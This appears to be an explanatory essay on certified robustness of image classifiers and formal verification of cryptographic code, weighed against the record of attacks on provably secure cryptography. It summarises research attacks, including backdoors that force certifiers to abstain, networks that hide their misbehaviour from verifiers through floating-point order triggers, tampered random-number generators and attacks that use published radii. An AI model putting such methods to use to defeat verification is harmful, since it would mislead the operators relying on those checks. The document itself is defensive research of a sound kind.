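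Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 digits automatically, by moving each one towards a similar-looking digit of another class, and one of them drew 50 more by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new class. With changes of up to 0.4, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the hand-made ones succeeded. The labellers all agreed on 98 out of 100 originals.

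The certified model gave the original label for 96% of the automatic examples, roughly as its proof would suggest. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the hand-made ones, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. Tramèr and colleagues called the proof "mathematically correct" but said it did not deliver 87% accuracy under attack, because many of the permitted changes alter the true class.

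Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the successful automatically generated examples with changes of up to 0.3, an undefended model agreed with people 33% of the time, while a model trained to resist attacks of that size never agreed with them.

Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable with a simple measure of distance. Suppose a picture is 3 away from the nearest picture of another class and 5 away from a slightly shifted copy of itself. A robustness radius of 2 leaves the shifted copy unprotected, and a radius of 6 forces the model to misclassify the picture from the other class. A better measure would place every picture of the same class nearer than any picture of another class. But anyone with such a measure could classify perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing one is as hard as solving the original task.

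The certified model did well on ordinary test digits because they contain few of these in-between shapes. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, even after changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. A model that relies on features like this can have both high accuracy and large certificates.

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to such large changes. Later work found a milder version of the problem in photographs. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 model. It withstood standard attacks with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 on 73.7% of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4, which can read images, then labelled the 2,629 images on which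 the model had failed.

They judged that 727 of these no longer fitted their original labels. About 39% of the 727 clearly showed a class different from the original label, and the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer by that label. In those cases the model was arguably right to change its answer, but a certificate for 8/255 would have required it to keep the old one. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed excluding the 727 pictures from the benchmark, which would raise the model's score to 79.5%.

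The study was small, and its models had no certificates. Jiang and colleagues certified about a third of CIFAR-10 pictures against changes of this size, but those may mostly be pictures that are hard to turn into something else. Two other studies had results similar to those of Bartoldson and colleagues. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small L2 changes designed to fool robust models strongly disrupted what people saw, while changes designed to fool ordinary models had very little effect on people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes preliminary tests on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, in which most people took a picture of a house for a road after a change within 8/255.

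Training on both kinds of adversarial example can reduce the conflict. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) started with an MNIST model that resisted no ordinary attacks but agreed with people on 80% of the hand-made invariance examples. Adversarial training raised resistance to 89% but lowered agreement to 58%. Training on both kinds at once gave 79% resistance and 71% agreement. People had to label the training examples because the automatic method's labels were unreliable.

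### What attackers can learn from a radius

A system that publishes its certified radii gives attackers information about where to search. No adversarial example exists inside the radius around the original input, so an attacker can skip that region. Once she finds an input that the system misclassifies, she can use that input's certified radius to see how far she can move back towards the original while keeping the wrong classification.

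*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in an attack. The paper reports that the attack found smaller adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced their median size by more than 10%. The table compares the attack with PGD, a standard attack, on smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5.

| Pictures | Success, new attack | Success, PGD | Median L2 change, new attack | Median L2 change, PGD |
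|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

On ImageNet, the new attack failed much more often than PGD. The medians include only successful attacks, so part of its advantage there may come from failing on the harder pictures. But it took only 4.5 seconds per picture, compared with 51 for PGD. It also beat PGD on an MNIST model certified by bound propagation, so the weakness isn't limited to smoothing.

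The certificates remain valid, and publishing them only makes it easier to find adversarial examples outside the radius. This helps attackers most when they can't inspect the model, since those who have a copy can calculate the radii themselves.

Withholding the radius isn't enough to keep it secret. Anyone who sees that 99% of the votes went to one class and knows that σ is 0.5 can calculate that the radius is 1.16. The attack still outperformed others when the attacker had to estimate σ. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommended releasing only the predicted class, without vote shares or confidence scores. They acknowledged that a determined attacker could still train a substitute model and study that, but expected this to take considerably more effort.

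### Forcing a system to abstain

A cautious system can refuse to act on any answer that has no certificate and pass the input to a person or a simpler program. An attacker may then aim to prevent certification. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) gives examples of this. In one, a sticker on a traffic sign makes a self-driving car hand control back to its driver. In another, code hidden in many apps overwhelms an app store's review staff.

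In one experiment on MNIST, their attacker planted a backdoor by adding 1% of poisoned examples to the training data of a network trained for certification. The network still certified 97.2% of ordinary test digits for L-infinity changes of up to 0.02, but only 33.8% of digits that carried her mark, a small white square in the corner. On traffic signs, with a limit of 0.005, the mark reduced the certified share from 82.2% to 40.8%.

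An attacker who controlled the whole training process was even more successful. With a limit of 0.05, the attacker's MNIST network certified 94.1% of ordinary digits and none of the marked ones, though it classified 98.6% of the marked digits correctly. An operator who tested the network only on ordinary data would not have noticed the attack.

When the model refuses to answer, a person must answer instead, and Lorenz and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly a thousand times as long. If the model takes one unit of time per answer and a person takes 1,000, the average time in the first MNIST experiment is 29 units for an ordinary digit and 663 for a marked one.

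Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors. Two detected nothing, and the third, which removes inactive neurons, restored only part of the lost certification. They advised operators to build a fallback that can handle the system's full load, and called for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain.

Some attacks of this kind need no access to the training data. Vo and colleagues rarely got the certificate they wanted when they aimed for a particular wrong class and allowed a change of only 2. At a σ of 0.5, the single network abstained on 84% of the pictures. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes how an attacker can also lower the radius by tampering with the random numbers used for smoothing.

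### Restricting access and expecting less

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues recommended showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That would keep useful information from outsiders, but it wouldn't stop the Shadow Attack or the ghost certificates, which an attacker can prepare on her own copy of the model.

The other reply is to treat a certificate purely as a measure of stability. An operator could use it alongside other checks, such as human review or rules that screen inputs. Cullen and colleagues considered a missing certificate the only reliable signal, since it means that a small change might have altered the answer.

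They also discussed using the radius as a rough guide to risk, reasoning that adversarial examples tend to lie near the boundary between classes and so may have small radii, but they warned that no theory supports this rule. In the Shadow Attack experiments, the rule would have worked on average for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. It would have failed for CIFAR-10 at all four noise levels, because the attacked images had the larger radii.

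## When the running program differs from the object in the proof

A guarantee can fail even against an attacker who stays inside the threat model if the program that runs differs from the mathematical object in the proof. In cryptography, this mismatch occurs in libraries where only part of the code has a proof. In neural networks, rounding also causes it, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic.

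### The verification boundary

To verify a program formally, someone writes a specification of what it should do and a proof that the code does it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. Few programs are fully verified in this way. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code covered by machine-checked proofs and code trusted without them.

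Kobeissi examined two libraries from the company Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs. One, libcrux, contains encryption and signature code, including implementations of the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other, hpke-rs, encrypts messages to a public key. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software (2026), says Cryspen advertised libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance". Kobeissi reported thirteen flaws in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

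One of the nine bugs caused failures without an attacker. On some platforms, libcrux put the bytes of a number in the wrong order, which caused decryption failures in the post-quantum part of the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes others that attackers could have exploited without special access. Because hpke-rs left out a check, anyone able to send it a chosen public key could force the shared secret to zero. A single malformed message could crash a program that used one part of libcrux. Also, hpke-rs numbered the messages in a session with a 32-bit counter that silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. Someone who recorded a session that long could then forge messages under one cipher or read them under another.

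Symbolic Software wrote that Cryspen later adopted its fixes. Such fixes correct the code but don't extend the proofs to cover it, so the proofs wouldn't rule out the next mistake in the same code either.

One of the four flaws inside the boundary was a wrong number in the specification of ML-KEM. When ML-KEM (formerly Kyber) compresses a number, it adds 1,664 before dividing by 3,329 and rounding down. Adding half the divisor first makes the result round to the nearest whole number, and half of 3,329 is 1,664.5. Decompression goes the other way. It turns a number x of d bits back into a large one by multiplying by 3,329 and dividing by 2^d, so here the right number to add is half of 2^d. The specification added 1,664 again. For a single bit, where 2^d is 2, the results were far apart:

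| x | Standard: (3329x + 1) / 2, rounded down | Specification: (3329x + 1664) / 2, rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |

The running code used the right formula and the specification was wrong, so no proof could have shown that they matched. Anyone who tried to complete one would have found the mistake, but Cryspen's build settings made the proof checker accept that step without checking it.

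The specification of encryption also skipped a conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial. In a third case, Cryspen listed as proven a statement that certain 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, always fit in one bit. The default build skipped that proof because it was slow, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that ran it.

Nobody could have attacked users through these three errors, because the running code was correct each time. Cryspen has to correct the text and then run the checker to repair them. The fourth error was a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, which invalidated proofs about code optimised for certain Intel instructions.

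### What the developers answered

A week after the first disclosures, Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that libcrux was an early release, that only some of its modules had proofs, and that the code repository recorded which ones. He took the blame for the byte-order bug, which was in a fallback routine that his own test machines never used. He also wrote, before Symbolic Software published the errors in the ML-KEM specification, that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

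Bhargavan supported this with the record of HACL\*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from its 245,000 lines of verified source. The library also needs 1,800 lines of unverified C, little more than 1% of the length of the generated code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the unverified C.

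That record comes from one of the library's developers and doesn't include bugs that nobody has noticed. Still, Kobeissi's count fits the same pattern, with nine of the thirteen flaws in unverified code. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a specification is part of the "verified code". Bhargavan's statement was about programs, and in the three ML-KEM cases the programs were right. But Cryspen's users had also been wrongly told that a computer had checked certain proofs.

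Cryspen sells verified software and Symbolic Software offers audits, so both have a stake in the matter. Cryspen began rewriting its documentation to describe the guarantees more exactly. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories."

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. The same types of failure occurred in both, but the projects differed in how carefully they documented the boundary and whether they ran the proofs automatically after each change.

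Even a machine-checked proof may be about something other than the program that runs. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust programs into F\*, the language used for the proofs. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) found places where the translation changes a program's meaning or accepts facts without proof. Five demonstration programs passed their tests and were translated without a warning, yet each had a security gap. An attacker could exploit this only if she got her own code into the library or a programmer made the same mistake by accident.

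Bhargavan had named the translator among the things users must trust, along with the proof checker, the compiler and the system libraries. He also wrote that Cryspen does not guarantee constant-time behaviour in the compiled program, because compilers can add branches that depend on secrets.

### Proofs that state their scope

Developers can avoid much of this confusion by saying exactly what a proof covers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which the company's AI model Claude wrote in a project with the firm Theorem. All the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with huge numbers of inputs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the proofs' total length at 180 million lines.

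EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee covering 239 entry points, the small test programs through which OSS-Fuzz sends inputs to a library. For each one, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 MB. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

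As described, the proofs don't cover the machine code that runs on an ordinary laptop, which has a different kind of processor. A program that calls the library differently from the test program may still crash. A library can also return a wrong answer and exit normally, or take an amount of time that depends on a secret. The result is still useful because memory errors are a common way to break into a computer, and Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

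Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI to prove security properties of Signal's main library. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how 64-bit Arm processors carry out instructions. Because the proofs are about the machine code, nobody needs to trust the compiler.

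The remaining trusted lines are specifications, like the ML-KEM specification in which Symbolic Software found two errors. Another new library, Verified Garbage (2026), acknowledges this. AI models wrote its code, proofs and specifications. The code and proofs need no human review because a computer checks them, but people had to read the specifications.

### One sum with two answers

Cryptographic software usually calculates with exact whole numbers, and can fail badly if it uses approximations instead. In *AI meets Cryptography 1*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) reported a critical bug, which Cloudflare has since fixed, in its experimental library CIRCL. Code that lets several people share an RSA key lost precision because it used floating-point numbers. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers for all their calculations.

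A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, as in scientific notation. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^53, which is about nine quadrillion, but just above that only every second one. When a computer adds 1 to 2^53, it rounds the result back to 2^53. The order of a calculation therefore matters, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed with a single sum:

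(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

Each layer of a neural network adds up many products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of pictures the network handles at once. The order can also change from one run to the next if several parts of a processor share the work. As a result, the same network can give slightly different scores for the same picture.

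Szász and colleagues called a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the network can produce on the machine where it runs.

Careful verifiers deal with rounding by interval arithmetic. They replace each number by a range, and always round the lower end down and the upper end up. Applied to the sum above, the method gives different ranges for the two orders:

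1. In the first order, 2^53 + 1 lies between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2. After the subtraction, the result lies between 0 and 2.
2. In the second order, the computer can represent every intermediate result exactly, so the range shrinks to the single number 1.

Both ranges contain the exact answer, 1, so the method is sound in theory. But a verifier that uses the second order will compute a range that excludes 0, the result a computer gets by using the first order.

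Szász and colleagues proved that if a machine may add numbers in any order, then for every rounding rule there is a sum for which a verifier that picks an unsuitable order misses a possible output. Sorting the numbers by size first doesn't reliably find the lowest possible result, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard. More refined verifiers have the same weakness, because on a plain sum they do little more than interval arithmetic. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help either, unless the deployed network also calculated exactly.

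They also proved that the verifier's range does contain the machine's output if the machine always adds in one known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding.

### Rounding errors in ordinary networks

If nobody has tampered with the network, an attacker has to find a picture so close to a class boundary that rounding error determines its predicted class. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that such pictures exist, using an attacker who could choose the inputs but not change the network. Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of ordinary pictures until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, only just certified them. They then searched the certified region for a picture that the running network classified differently.

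The experiment used 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran the networks with five implementations of convolution, for 320 cases in total. The search succeeded in 82 of them. Of those 82, 32 came from the implementation with the largest rounding errors, which rearranges the calculation to save time.

CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, gave no false certificates for these pictures. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but none of the adjusted ones. Bound propagation usually underestimates the true robustness radius, and that slack can be much larger than a rounding error. A complete verifier has no such slack, so it is more exposed to rounding errors.

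Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, went further by attacking certificates for unaltered test images. Their attacker has a copy of the model and can ask for the certified radius of any input. The attack succeeds if it changes the predicted class with a change to the input no larger than the radius. Measuring that change also involves rounding, so there are two settings. In the weaker one, the size computed by an ordinary program must be within the radius, though the true size may be slightly larger. In the stronger one, the true size must be within the radius.

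| Certified model | Success, weaker setting | Success, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | Up to 23% | Up to 0.16% |
| Small MNIST network, solver-based verifier | 15.8% | Not tested |
| Tiny MNIST network, bound propagation | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Smoothed MNIST classifier | Up to 21% | Not tested |

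All of these figures should be zero, apart from the 0.1% failure rate that randomized smoothing allows. But the neural network results are weaker evidence than they look. Success against the linear classifiers fell sharply when Jin and colleagues required the true size of the change to be within the radius. Much of the success without this requirement may therefore come from mismeasuring the change, and nobody knows how much of the 15.8% would remain if it were applied.

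The practical harm from such an attack is also small. In one of their examples, the error in the radius appeared in the thirteenth decimal place. An attacker who can exceed the radius slightly doesn't need rounding errors, because misclassified inputs lie just outside an exact radius.

The errors can be larger, so a defender cannot fix this by subtracting a little from every radius, or by verifying a network for changes of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jin and colleagues found that the error grows with the number of operations and depends on the data. They could construct a linear classifier that failed even after the defender had taken 0.1 off the radius. In an extreme example, with very large inputs and very small weights, the computed radius was wrong by about 1,000.

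They proposed calculating the radius by interval arithmetic and reporting the lower end of the range. If the certification method is sound in exact arithmetic and each of its steps has a safely rounded version, the reported radius can't exceed the one in the theorem. With this repair, their attacks on random linear classifiers never succeeded in either setting. They did not test the repair on neural networks. Safe rounding corrects the defender's calculation of the radius, but the classifier still rounds when it runs. According to Szász and colleagues, a verifier can account for that rounding only if the order of the operations is known.

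Jia and Rinard suggested removing the errors from the network instead. In a quantized network, every result is a multiple of some fixed step. If the step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, the computer can round each result to the nearest multiple and recover the exact value. The network then runs exactly as the verifier models it. But designers have to train a different kind of network, and in 2020 researchers knew much less about making such networks robust.

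### Networks that hide their behaviour from a verifier

An attacker can do far more damage if she supplies the network. Jia and Rinard gave the example of a company that accepts an outside network once a verifier has certified it as robust. When they could choose the network's design and weights, they also got CROWN to certify robustness wrongly for all five implementations of convolution.

Szász and colleagues planted hidden behaviour in an MNIST network that classified 98.11% of test digits correctly. Certain properties of the machine running it, such as its numerical precision or the order in which it adds numbers, triggered the behaviour and reduced accuracy to 0.11%. The trigger did not depend on the input image, so an operator could test the network thoroughly on one machine and see nothing wrong.

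The tests of the networks triggered by order covered eight environments: every combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. One network failed on a graphics processor when given one picture at a time, but worked normally on the same processor when given ten at once.

They then ran eight verifiers on the networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They used three configurations of β-CROWN, for ten set-ups in all, and checked 100 test digits in each. A verifier passed the test only if it certified none of the digits.

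| What switches the behaviour on | Environments where it appeared | Set-ups that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, 32-bit or 64-bit | The targeted precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

According to Szász and colleagues, the four successes in the third row were accidents, because those verifiers happened to calculate wider ranges or perhaps to add numbers in a different order. The hardest network is a less convincing example, since its hidden behaviour never appeared on a real machine. Szász and colleagues answered that nobody can list every order of addition a complicated system might use, so a practically sound verifier has to allow for all of them. In exact arithmetic that network behaves normally, so a verifier can certify it without making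 any theoretical mistake.

These results show that a certificate is poor protection against a dishonest supplier who knows where the network will run. They don't show that certified networks from honest developers are unsafe. An attacker might also interfere with the machine rather than the network. Szász and colleagues cited a study by Shanmugavelu and others in which changing only the order of the operations made a network misclassify some inputs.

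Szász and colleagues offered no general repair, but their positive theorem restores the guarantee if the operator fixes the precision, the rounding and the order of every addition, and the verifier reproduces all of them. Many systems can't meet that condition because they run on varied hardware or divide the work unpredictably. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, might be easier to verify because its rounding errors have a known limit.

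### Tampered random numbers

Randomized smoothing depends on a random number generator that is separate from the network. Its theorem assumes Gaussian noise, and the program gets that noise from the generator. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson tested what happens when an attacker controls the generator, which doesn't require changing the network or the image.

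That level of access is hard to get, but someone has had it before. The US National Security Agency promoted a random number generator with a hidden weakness, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its libraries. An attacker might also work for a cloud service that supplies the noise, or for one that receives noisy pictures from customers and replaces their noise with its own.

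Dahiya and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with a σ of 0.25 and 10,000 votes each. They compared the radii from several tampered generators with those from the original, using only pictures that both assigned to the same class. Accuracy stayed close to normal, so an operator who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the tampering. The table shows the most powerful of the tampered generators and the two that were hardest to detect. The last column shows how many of 1,000 bit sequences passed NIST's simplest test, which compares the number of ones and zeros.

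| Generator | Largest overstatement of a radius | Radii more than doubled | Sequences that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 991 |
| Most powerful | 81 times | 18% | 0 |
| Hard to detect | 18 times | 5% | 299 |
| Hardest to detect | 6 times | 4% | 309 |

The 81-fold figure makes the effect sound larger than it usually was. With 10,000 votes and a σ of 0.25, no certified radius can exceed about 0.8, so a radius that grew 81-fold must have started at 0.01 or less, which is almost no certificate. The doubled radii are more worrying, because an operator who relied on one would believe that no adversarial examples existed within it. Dahiya and colleagues cited a result by Cohen and colleagues that the chance of finding an adversarial example for a smoothed ImageNet classifier is 17% within 1.5 times the true radius and 53% within twice that radius.

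Whether the tests NIST recommends detect the tampering depends on how much data the tester uses, though the paper's summary says the tampering escaped them. The sequences in the table were a million bits long, and NIST expects at least 980 out of 1,000 to pass. At that length, three tests caught every tampered generator, but NIST's minimum length for those three is only 100 bits. The two generators hardest to detect passed at short lengths, and their pass rates dropped clearly only above 100,000 bits. The generator behind the 81-fold error was among the easier ones to catch.

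NIST designed its tests for cryptography, where random bits must be unpredictable. Smoothing needs the noise that the program makes from those bits to follow a bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues therefore also tested the finished noise. With 5,000 samples, a standard test of normality detected the first two tampered generators in the table but missed the third. None of the normality tests they tried detected every variant reliably.

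Unlike the problem with the order of additions, this one is simple to fix in principle. If the operator installs an uncompromised generator, the smoothing theorem applies again and the network needs no change. But no statistical test can prove that a generator is uncompromised. Dahiya and colleagues recommended that experts examine a generator's design and code for backdoors, and that standards require larger samples and tests of the noise itself.

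Cryptographers who distrust a computer's random numbers can pass them through their own generator, because they need relatively few. Certifying one colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 100,000 votes takes about 15 billion random numbers, so developers choose fast generators. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, uses one whose designers weakened a cipher to make it faster. Checking the numbers during certification is also impractical because the NIST tests alone take hours.

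## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The history of side-channel attacks is a warning about certified classifiers only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. The argument from precedent has four premises:

1. A security proof restricts only attackers who stay inside its threat model.
2. Attackers have often broken proven cryptography from outside the model.
3. A certified radius is a proof of the same form.
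4. People who attack classifiers can act outside the radius.

The conclusion is that a certified radius alone does not establish that a classifier is secure in practice.

If a certificate covers only changes within its radius and attackers can make other changes, it can't rule out a successful attack. This would be true even if nobody had ever broken a proven encryption scheme. The record of cryptography is relevant to a stronger claim, that attackers probably will exploit the gap once certified classifiers protect something valuable. How well the record supports that claim depends on how bad it is and how closely the two fields resemble each other.

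Nobody disputes that a security proof applies only to attackers covered by its model. Damgård's *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* defends security proofs but gives this limit as one of four reasons the phrase "provable security" is misleading.

### How often attackers broke proven schemes

In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) collected dozens of cases in which a proof gave less protection than people expected. They described the history of TLS as a cycle in which cryptographers proved a model of the protocol secure, attackers exploited a detail that the model left out, and designers changed both the protocol and the model. The padding attacks were one example, and the BEAST attack of 2011 was another. Krawczyk's proof had assumed a fresh random starting value each time, but TLS 1.0 started each encryption from the last block of the previous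 one, and BEAST exploited this.

Some of the cases involve a different kind of failure. When two Bluetooth devices agree on a key, they exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and their owner checks that the numbers match, which should reveal any tampering. Bluetooth calculated this number from the first coordinates only, but Yehuda Lindell assumed in his 2009 security proof that it depended on both. In 2018, Biham and Neumann showed that an intruder could alter the second coordinates, pass the check and know the key a quarter of the time. Lindell's proof covered a different protocol from the one Bluetooth used, so the intruder didn't need any ability that the threat model excluded.

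A list of failures also doesn't give a failure rate, and Koblitz and Menezes did not count the proven schemes that have held up. *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024) covers the recorded vulnerabilities of all widely used cryptographic libraries. Side channels accounted for 19.4% and problems of cryptographic design and implementation for 27.5%. In libraries written in C and C++, memory errors caused or worsened 48.4%. These figures don't show whether schemes with proofs fail less often than schemes without them.

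### Attackers avoid what a proof rules out

If a proof is correct and its assumptions are true, every successful attack must come from outside the threat model or exploit a difference between the program and the proof. So when attacks on proven schemes come from outside the model, that may be a sign that the proofs are working. Suppose a scheme would have had ten weaknesses, six that an attacker inside the model could use and four that require something more. A designer who insists on a proof has to remove the six. All later attacks then come from outside the model, but only four weaknesses remain instead of ten.

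Koblitz and Menezes credited Brian Snow, formerly of the US National Security Agency, with the related point that security proofs help attackers by showing which kinds of attack aren't worth trying. Attackers therefore had reason to concentrate on whatever the proof left out, so the successful attacks on record are a biased sample.

As evidence that proofs help, Damgård pointed to Bleichenbacher's attack on the older RSA padding, which had no security reduction. The attack bypassed the problem of inverting RSA, and Damgård argued that even a very inefficient reduction to that problem would have excluded it. This is right if the reduction covers attackers who can keep sending ciphertexts after they have seen the one they want to read. OAEP's original 1994 proof did not cover such attackers.

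Bleichenbacher's attack works whenever a server visibly rejects a badly formed message. Manger's attack on OAEP also needs the server to reveal the reason for the rejection, which a careful programmer can prevent. OAEP's proof therefore limits such attacks to flaws in the implementation. But if the implementation does leak the reason, Manger's attack is much faster than Bleichenbacher's.

Verified software allows a more direct test, because researchers have deliberately searched the proven parts for bugs as well as the rest. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that coordinate many computers. They found 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results, according to their summary as quoted by Jones (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Faria (2017), in a message with the same title, added that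 the bugs occurred where verified components meet other ones, for example in the specifications and auxiliary tools. The team found none in the verified protocols, although it looked specifically for bugs there and spent more than eight months on the process.

Three systems are a small sample, and these proofs concern correct behaviour, not secrecy. Still, the result supports the view that proofs tend to hold within their scope. Kobeissi's audit of cryptographic libraries had similar but less clear-cut results, since some of the flaws were in specifications or proofs.

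The selection effect therefore weakens the record as evidence against proofs. This is little comfort to someone who relies on a proof alone, because she loses her secret wherever the attack came from. The effect also suggests that if certificates work, attackers will stop looking inside the certified radius, as the attack that uses published radii to skip that region already does.

### What critics and defenders disagree about

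Koblitz and Menezes quoted an early claim by Victor Shoup that a security proof rules out "all possible shortcuts, even ones we have not yet even imagined". They replied that history had proved him wrong "again and again". They wanted cryptographers to say "argument" instead of "proof of security", because they thought people accept a theorem without question and expect not to understand it, whereas an argument invites them to look for weaknesses.

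Critics and defenders of provable security agree that proofs are useful but limited. Koblitz and Menezes accepted that proofs force designers to be precise and let testers concentrate on the attacks that remain. Damgård preferred the term "security reduction" and acknowledged that a proof never shows absolute security. In a comment on Lipton's *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), the cryptographer Jonathan Katz wrote that his colleagues understood the limitations as well as Koblitz did, but considered proofs an essential first step.

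They disagree about how much the search for a proof should influence a design. Damgård thought designers should always aim for a proof, because a component that seems to serve only the proof may prevent an attack nobody has thought of. His example is an attacker who records a network's encrypted traffic and then breaks into some of the computers, choosing each target based on what she has learned so far. Intuitively, she should learn only the messages sent to those computers. Nobody had managed to prove this for ordinary public-key encryption. A special kind of encryption had a proof, but it required the sender and receiver to exchange extra messages and create new keys every time. Damgård saw nothing wrong with using the ordinary kind, as long as people understood they were taking a risk.

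Koblitz and Menezes worried about what designers add or remove for the sake of a proof. Additions complicate a system and can create new side channels. As an example of a removal, they described a variant of the MQV key-exchange protocol. MQV checked public keys to stop a known attack, but the variant's designer dropped this check, which the security proof didn't seem to need. The proof turned out to have flaws, and some versions of the variant were open to that same attack.

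Rogaway described a more productive response to such failures, which is to change the definition of security. In 1997 Rogaway and colleagues defined encryption with a shared key as protecting only privacy. But programmers often assumed it also detected tampering, and Rogaway concluded that "users will misuse any tool that provides less than they expect". Between 2000 and 2006, he and others developed a definition that covers both.

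In the new game, the attacker gets either the real encryption and decryption functions or a fake pair, in which encryption returns random bits and decryption rejects every ciphertext. She may not ask to decrypt a ciphertext that the encryption function gave her. If she can't tell which pair she has, the ciphertexts reveal nothing useful about the messages except their length, and she can't create a valid ciphertext herself. TLS 1.3 allows only encryption of this kind.

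The evidence supports each side on a different point. Rogaway's approach dealt with a whole family of attacks on the way TLS combined encryption with tamper detection, but it has done less about leaks from hardware. Koblitz and Menezes called it hopeless to model those leaks formally and recommended practical countermeasures instead. The experiments with masking on a real chip suggest "hopeless" is too strong, since engineers could test some of the assumptions, but the resulting theorem guaranteed nothing for that chip.

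### Two ways in which the guarantees differ

A certified radius has the same logical form as a security proof, but it needs no unproven hardness assumption. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) distinguishes hardness assumptions, which are true or false regardless of where they are used, from modelling assumptions, which depend on the setting. For example, factoring a given number is equally hard in every application, but the assumption that an attacker makes only small changes may be reasonable for one classifier and wrong for another.

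Certificates don't depend on a hardness assumption, so they can't fail because one turns out to be false. Koblitz and Menezes described an encryption scheme that relied on the hardness of a newly invented problem and supposedly offered at least 80 bits of security. Other researchers recovered its private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another. This difference weakens the precedent only slightly, though, because side-channel attacks leave the hardness assumption true and exploit the modelling assumptions, which certificates also need.

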